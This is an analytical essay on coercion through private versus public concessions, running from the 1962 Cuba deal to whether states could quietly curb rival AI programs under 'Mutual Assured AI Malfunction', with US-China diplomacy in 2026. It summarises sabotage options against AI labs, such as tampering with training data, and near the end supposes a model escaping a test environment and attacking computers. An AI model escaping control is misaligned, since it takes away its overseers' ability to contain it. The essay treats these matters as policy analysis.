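Public promises seem to have an advantage over secret ones. In a model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, summarised by Cebul and colleagues, public assurances can help settle a crisis if leaders suffer at home for breaking them. Leaders who break a secret promise don't face that punishment.

The 1962 promises over Cuba show how vague a private understanding can become. The United States never formally pledged not to invade, partly because Fidel Castro had blocked the inspections that were supposed to come first. In December 1962 Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union had visibly kept its word, but the American promise would take years to prove. By 1970 Kissinger was telling Nixon's advisers that there was no binding agreement, only "a series of parallel statements". Nixon asked whether the CIA could restart its program of using Cuban exiles against Castro.

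Yet the United States did not invade Cuba, and it removed the Jupiters even though the Soviets had nothing in writing. It had little reason to keep obsolete missiles, and Soviet officials could have revealed the deal if it had kept them. A secret bargain gives each government information that could embarrass the other, which may help enforce the bargain. This probably explains why Khrushchev wanted a letter and why Robert Kennedy returned it.

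Breaking a secret promise can also be difficult. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, point out that officials have to talk to each other to plan a hostile policy, and other governments may find out. Hiding these discussions takes effort and makes the policy worse. A government that keeps up a friendly appearance therefore gives some evidence that it is sincere, especially if its policymaking is hard to conceal. This evidence is more reassuring about an invasion, which takes months to plan, than about an embargo that a president could reimpose in a day.

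Some of Pauly's methods for making assurances credible work well in private. A coercer can attach a separate threat to each demand, so that meeting one demand brings relief even if others remain. It can restrain allies and officials who might carry out the punishment anyway. It can also show the target what the coercer already knows, so that conceding reveals nothing new. In 2003 American and British officials spent months privately sharing intelligence with Libya before it agreed to give up its weapons programs. The United States intervened against Qaddafi in 2011 although the agreement was public by then, so a public bargain doesn't guarantee the target's safety either.

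A coercer can also keep the demand private while making the promise public. The large state's president might announce a long-term trade agreement with the neighbour without mentioning the radar. Imposing an embargo later would make the president look foolish, and voters in the neighbouring country would see a benefit rather than a surrender.

### Checking compliance and preventing a reversal

American planners at first wanted to forbid the Soviets from storing spare parts for missile submarines in Cuba, basing repair technicians there or providing facilities for crews to rest. They left these bans out of the note to Dobrynin because compliance would have been difficult to verify. A private agreement has to cover things the coercer can check with its own intelligence, unless the target secretly lets inspectors in. Verification was difficult even in a harbour that could be photographed from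 the air, and it would be harder for work done on computers.

The coercer's own public may not believe in a concession that nobody admits to. In February 1971, Rarick told the House of Representatives that the Soviet base was operational (*Kissinger's Credibility Cap*, 1971). Nixon's officials could have answered by revealing the private exchanges, but that would have ended the Soviet government's deniability.

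A target may also be tempted to reverse the concession once attention has moved elsewhere. Suppose the neighbour could regain the 4 it lost by secretly switching the radar back on. If it still thinks the chance of an embargo after discovery is 0.5, its expected loss from being discovered is 5, so the threat will deter it only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. If the neighbour has become more convinced that the large state is serious, and puts the chance of an embargo at 0.8, that threshold falls to 50%.

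Resentment over a concession can also hurt the coercer later. As the Soviet missiles left Cuba in 1962, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this again. *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger in October 1970 that the Soviet Union might respond to Cienfuegos as it had to the missile crisis, with a large military build-up, though Sonnenfeldt admitted that the theory was unprovable. Keeping a retreat out of the newspapers would not prevent such a reaction, because the generals who would ask for more weapons would already know about it.

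A target can do something irreversible and still hide its reason. In 1963 crews destroyed the Jupiter missiles so thoroughly that nobody could identify the remains, and most crew members did not know that a secret deal lay behind their orders. The cover story may also have helped make the removal permanent, because the United States had told its allies that the Jupiters were obsolete and would have found it awkward to bring them back. Other cover stories make a concession easier to reverse. A navy that has called its visit a training exercise can hold another one, and a government that has closed a reactor for maintenance, as Taiwan did in 1977, has a reason to reopen it.

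## Could a prestige AI program be curtailed quietly?

A government that wanted to stop a rival's most advanced AI work would have to deal with national pride, leaks and inspections, as the United States did with nuclear programs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no major power would let a rival build it alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

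"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe actions a government could take against a rival's AI program. It could begin by spying on the rival's AI laboratories, then secretly tamper with their training data or make their chips fail more often. After that, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, strike the data center with missiles, or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

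One activity they want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall research went only ten times faster than it does today, a decade of progress would take a year.

A threat against starting a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, is deterrence, and a target could comply by doing nothing. But the line between deterrence and compellence may soon blur. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI will speed up AI research gradually. A government could let its laboratories hand a little more of the work to AI each month. A coercer that objected later would be engaged in compellence, because it would be asking them to stop something they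 were already doing.

### Communicating a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the red lines can start out vague and that the two governments can clarify them in continuing talks. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly what would count, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

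A government could follow this advice and still make its demands privately. It could announce that it would sabotage any intelligence recursion, then tell its rival in private which project worried it. The public announcement would make the threat more believable without naming a target, much as American nonproliferation laws did. But it would also make people suspicious. If the rival then slowed its AI research for no obvious reason, journalists would know to ask whether it had given in to a threat.

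Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never find out who was responsible. That seems right for deterrence, but the argument doesn't extend to compellence, because a target that doesn't know who is attacking it, or why, can't work out what would make the attacks stop.

A coercer could solve this by carrying out a small covert attack and privately admitting to it. The target's leaders would then have better evidence that the threat was serious, and their public would still know nothing. In terms of the radar example, p would rise but a would not. The coercer would have to admit to the attack because training runs are unpredictable and engineers could mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. But the admission would show the target which weakness to fix, just as the American satellite photographs showed India what to hide.

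Both governments might find private threats hard to believe. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might think it was bluffing. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay American AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This comes from multiplying three personal estimates:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence;
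- a 60% chance that China would then attack American AI projects;
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

The last estimate matters most here, and Delaney's reasons for doubting it include the humiliation of appearing to submit.

### What governments have promised

China published a national AI plan in 2017, and its leading laboratories frame their ambitions around the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). President Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, which Chinese commentators took as a sign that it was gaining the upper hand. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

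These are promises about leadership, and most people can judge leadership only by what they see. Releasing an impressive AI model can bring prestige much as a nuclear test does, though the effect is weaker because a rival may release a better model a few months later. The Chinese company DeepSeek shocked financial markets and surprised senior American officials when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

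Hardly anyone outside a laboratory knows or cares how much of its research is done by AI systems without supervision. A government could therefore limit this research without giving up anything its people were proud of, at least at first. If the country's models later fell behind, the public would notice, but it might blame the companies or a shortage of chips rather than a foreign threat.

It is hard to say how severely either public would punish its leaders for a concession on AI. Speeches show what governments have promised, which may differ from what citizens care about. Delaney thinks most Americans don't prioritize overwhelming superiority over other countries and would much rather avoid a nuclear war. If so, *a* could be quite small among American voters. It could be larger among officials and legislators, given the professional pressure to be hawkish on China that Cerny and Truex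 found.

In China, the threat may do leaders more political harm than the limit itself, as it did in Quek and Johnston's experiment. But that experiment concerned a conflict with Japan, and people may feel differently about computer research.

### Who would notice?

A government could make several kinds of concession on AI, some much easier to hide than others. The table roughly compares them.

| Concession | Who would notice | Possible cover story | What a foreign government could check |
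| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require people to approve steps in AI-run research | Researchers and managers | A new safety procedure | Very little without inspectors or informants |
| Cancel one large training run | Research staff, and perhaps investors | A technical fault or a tight budget | Whether a data center is busy, but not what it is computing |
| Cancel a model's release | Staff, investors, customers and competitors | Safety testing | That the model is not on sale, but not whether the laboratory uses it |
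| Postpone a new data center | Builders, local officials, investors and satellite operators | Delays in power supply or financing | Construction, fairly easily |
| Shut an existing data center | All of these, plus users | Maintenance or an upgrade | The shutdown, but not whether the work has moved elsewhere |

Most coercers would gain little from a cancelled release. It would disappoint customers and hurt national pride, but the laboratory could still use the model for research, which is the main danger for a coercer worried about an intelligence recursion.

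The United States would find it hard to keep a concession secret. Private companies make most of the country's important decisions about AI, and AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. The president would have to restrain all of them, or enough of them to satisfy China. Each laboratory has employees who might talk, investors who would want an explanation and competitors who might complain to Congress.

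However, the companies would have an unusually good cover story. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for leading AI laboratories to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). If the laboratories slowed down a few months later, many people would assume that their executives had meant what they said. Delaney similarly suggests that the American government could attribute a slowdown to its own worries about safety. That would be awkward for Trump, who played down calls for the government to slow AI development, so the explanation would sound better coming from the companies.

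China could probably hide a concession more easily. Its leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked. Officials could give instructions to a few executives and censor any speculation about the reason.

The Chinese government also has safety rules that could serve as a cover story. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a framework published under the guidance of China's internet regulator in September 2024, which warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Under new guidelines from May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say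 over an agent's decisions.

A rule that people must approve what AI agents do in AI research would look like the next step in this policy. Xi has said that AI should "always remain under human control", so officials could present the rule as obedience to him. The cover story might be true, since Chinese regulators independently began worrying about loss of control. But China's habit of publishing its models would make other concessions harder to hide. If a company that normally released its models for anyone to download suddenly stopped, programmers around the world would notice.

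A narrow concession can be worthwhile for the target even when the risk of exposure is fairly high. Assume the same figures as in the radar example (w = 10, a = 7 and a belief of 0.5), and that a limit on AI research is a loss of 3 to the target. Conceding is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below about 29%, twice the 14% limit for the radar station. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, about 33 people could know it without exceeding that limit.

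### What could the coercer check?

The concessions easiest to hide from the public also tend to be the hardest for a foreign government to verify. AI Frontiers explains that governments can track a rival's chips, computing power and data centers fairly well, but are much worse at spotting new algorithms, model designs or better ways of using data. DeepSeek's developers partly credited better algorithms for a model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors.

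The same physical evidence can also have an innocent explanation. AI Frontiers notes that China could stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American analysts could mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. A target could also lie about how advanced its research was to avoid sabotage. To an outside observer, a laboratory that had quietly given in would look much like one that was hiding its progress.

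China and the United States would face this problem to different degrees. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, whose security AI Frontiers describes as shockingly lax. China could therefore hide a concession from its public but would struggle to prove to the United States that it had made one. An American concession might leak to the newspapers, but Chinese spies would also be able to gather evidence of compliance. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might not want American laboratories to adopt the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the laboratories are doing.

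The target could let inspectors in, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a coercer could demand this by threatening sabotage. MIRI finds the argument circular. To threaten sabotage for crossing a red line, the coercer must be able to detect the crossing, which may require the inspections it is trying to obtain. MIRI suggests that the coercer could threaten something else, such as property unrelated to AI, but says this seems unprecedented and that states have reason to resist the blackmail.

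An inspection by foreign officials would also be difficult to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors instead, though they call the idea speculative. An AI system inside the data center would examine the code and commands, then report only whether the facility was obeying the agreed limits. The coercer would learn none of the laboratory's secrets, and no foreign officials would have to visit. Both sides would have to trust the system, and the target would have to give it access to every relevant computer.

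Without good inspections, a target could easily be tempted to cheat. Suppose it agrees to the limit on AI research, then considers secretly breaking it to regain the 3 it lost. If it still thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer would punish a violation, it will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is above 60%. A detection rate that high seems optimistic for a change in how researchers use AI inside a laboratory.

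Poor information can also discourage an honest target from conceding. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coercer will misread the evidence and attack even though the target has complied. This adds an expected loss of 2, which raises the total expected loss from conceding in private to 5. Resisting carries the same loss, so the target no longer has any reason to give in.

MIRI would prefer red lines around things that are easier to see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. The public could see these too, but the state could use a cover story to hide why it was limiting them. If it blamed the local grid for a data center opening two years late, few people would be surprised. Postponing new construction therefore looks like a more promising quiet concession than a secret promise about research methods, because the coercer could check it.

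Postponing a building would still be an imperfect solution. The laboratory could use its existing chips more efficiently or rent computing power abroad. The delay also would not stop an intelligence recursion already running in another building.

### What privacy cannot make cheaper

Privacy can spare a leader the punishment for yielding, a, but the target still loses what it gives up, c. For AI, c could be very large. Suppose that w = 10, a = 7 and the belief is 0.5, and that c is 9 if the target abandons the whole program and 3 if it accepts one narrow limit.

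| Demand | Loss from resisting | Loss from conceding in private | Loss from conceding in public | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandon the program (c = 9) | 5 | 9 | 16 | Fails either way |
| Accept one narrow limit (c = 3) | 5 | 3 | 10 | Succeeds only in private |

A public threat could be more believable. But even if the target were certain that the coercer would act, its loss from resisting would rise only to 10. That isn't enough to make the target abandon the program in public, and the target would also gain nothing by accepting the narrow limit.

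Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged. In the notation used here, w then equals c. The expected loss from resisting is p × c, which is smaller than c unless the attack is certain to come and succeed. The target might as well continue its program, even if it could give in without humiliation.

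Sabotage may also do less damage than its supporters expect. MIRI notes that a laboratory can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace. These exercises are a small sample, and the players weren't risking a real war.

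Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting its data centers, which leaves less for research. If it ignores every warning, other governments learn that it is dangerous and can prepare for something worse. Both points may be true, but they are reasons to expect delay and clearer information rather than compliance.

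Their best answer to RAND is that a coercer can aim its threats at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave the rest of the program alone. If sabotage would destroy a program worth 10 to the target, and giving up one method would lose it only 3, the target should comply in private once it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 30%. If sabotage would do only 4 worth of damage, the chance would have to be above 75%.

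This answer assumes that recursion is a small part of the program, but Hendrycks and Khoja call it the most plausible path to AI dominance. A government that shares their view wouldn't regard a ban on recursion as a narrow limit. It might think it was giving up its best chance of dominance, especially if its rival could carry on. A coercer may not find a demand that is narrow enough to accept and still removes the main danger.

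The coercer could make the demand easier to accept by following the same limit, because much of the target's loss would come from falling behind a rival that kept going. If a mutual halt reduced the target's loss from 9 to 4, the target would accept in private once it put the chance of sabotage above 40%. A joint agreement might also be much less humiliating in public, since neither government would seem to have surrendered. If the humiliation, a, also fell from 7 to 2, the target would accept publicly once it put the chance of sabotage above 60%. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

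Mutual limits on AI could help a government concede without public humiliation, as secrecy does in Kurizaki's argument. They would also be easier to inspect than secret limits, because officials could openly visit data centers on both sides. But neither government would accept them if it thought it could safely win the race, and a state that was far behind might have little to offer in return.

### Pressure on the Netherlands and the Emirates

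The United States has already pressed smaller countries over AI technology, mostly to cut their ties with China rather than to stop their own AI work. One case involves ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of its best machines to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials then lobbied the Dutch for months, and that Prime Minister Mark Rutte received an intelligence report on the dangers of the sale during a visit to the White House in July 2019. Soon afterwards his government decided not to renew the licence.

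This was an almost ideal quiet concession, because the Dutch complied by letting a document expire and the public didn't learn about the American pressure until about half a year later. However, Reuters described lobbying and shared intelligence but no explicit threat, and the Dutch may just have found the intelligence convincing.

Later concessions were more open. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached an understanding on chip-making equipment in January 2023 without publishing the terms. In March the Dutch trade minister announced new export controls in a letter to parliament that cited national security and named neither China nor ASML. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States had warned its allies that it might impose its own controls on foreign equipment containing American technology. The publicity didn't prevent the Dutch from widening their licensing rules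 that September, although the United States had already restricted some of the machines concerned.

The other case involves G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that American officials had privately pressed Emirati leaders over G42's links with Chinese companies. The next month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 it emerged that G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

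Xiao openly admitted that G42 was choosing between the two countries, so the concession was hardly secret. But a company announced it, and it sounded like a business decision. G42 also profited from the decision. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, and in May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build.

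Neither the Netherlands nor the United Arab Emirates had to give up something its people were proud of. ASML lost some Chinese sales but remained the world leader in its field, and G42 gave up Chinese partners to get the American chips it needed for a more ambitious program. Both countries also depend on the United States for their security, as South Korea and Taiwan did. The cases suggest that private pressure can redirect a national AI champion when the coercer has something better to offer. They are much weaker evidence of whether China or the United States would slow its own program.

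### China and the United States in 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 came closest to a public demand that China slow down. He argued for a global slowdown that would include China, but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt international efforts to govern AI, according to the Associated Press's *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026).

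The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China. A few days later, its *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the American executives' proposals to a desire to protect their market share.

That same weekend, however, China's minister of state security published an essay about the dangers of AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political system. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to discuss the dangers of AI in public, but they objected to an American telling them to slow down. Gruffydd-Jones's survey on women's rights found a similar reaction to American criticism.

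This is still weak evidence that a public ultimatum would fail. Amodei runs a company and had no way to threaten China. The American government wasn't asking for a slowdown either; Trump had dismissed the idea the day before Guo spoke. China also had a reason to reject the proposal whoever made it, because it would have left American companies with better chips. A private message with the same content would probably have failed too.

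The two governments made more progress when neither seemed to be giving in. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted new curbs. They still agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

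Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement limits how armies may use AI but not how laboratories develop it. It applies to both countries and fits what Xi had been saying for months, so the Chinese government had little reason to find it humiliating.

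The United States was also openly pressuring China at the time. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. The two leaders still reached an understanding on military AI. But the restrictions don't test whether public compellence works, because they are a way to weaken China's AI program directly rather than a threat China could end by complying.

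The new incident channel could help either government make a private demand about AI. Suppose a Chinese model escaped from a test environment and attacked American computers. The United States could report the incident through the channel and privately threaten to respond unless China shut the model down. China could then truthfully announce that it had found a technical fault. Unlike most cover stories, this one would also give the United States a specific model to ask about and a reason to expect evidence of a fix.

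For now this is only a possibility. In his November speech, Bessent gave no starting date for the channel and no details of how the governments would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The channel could also become less useful for warnings if one side used it for threats, because the other might stop reporting its own accidents.
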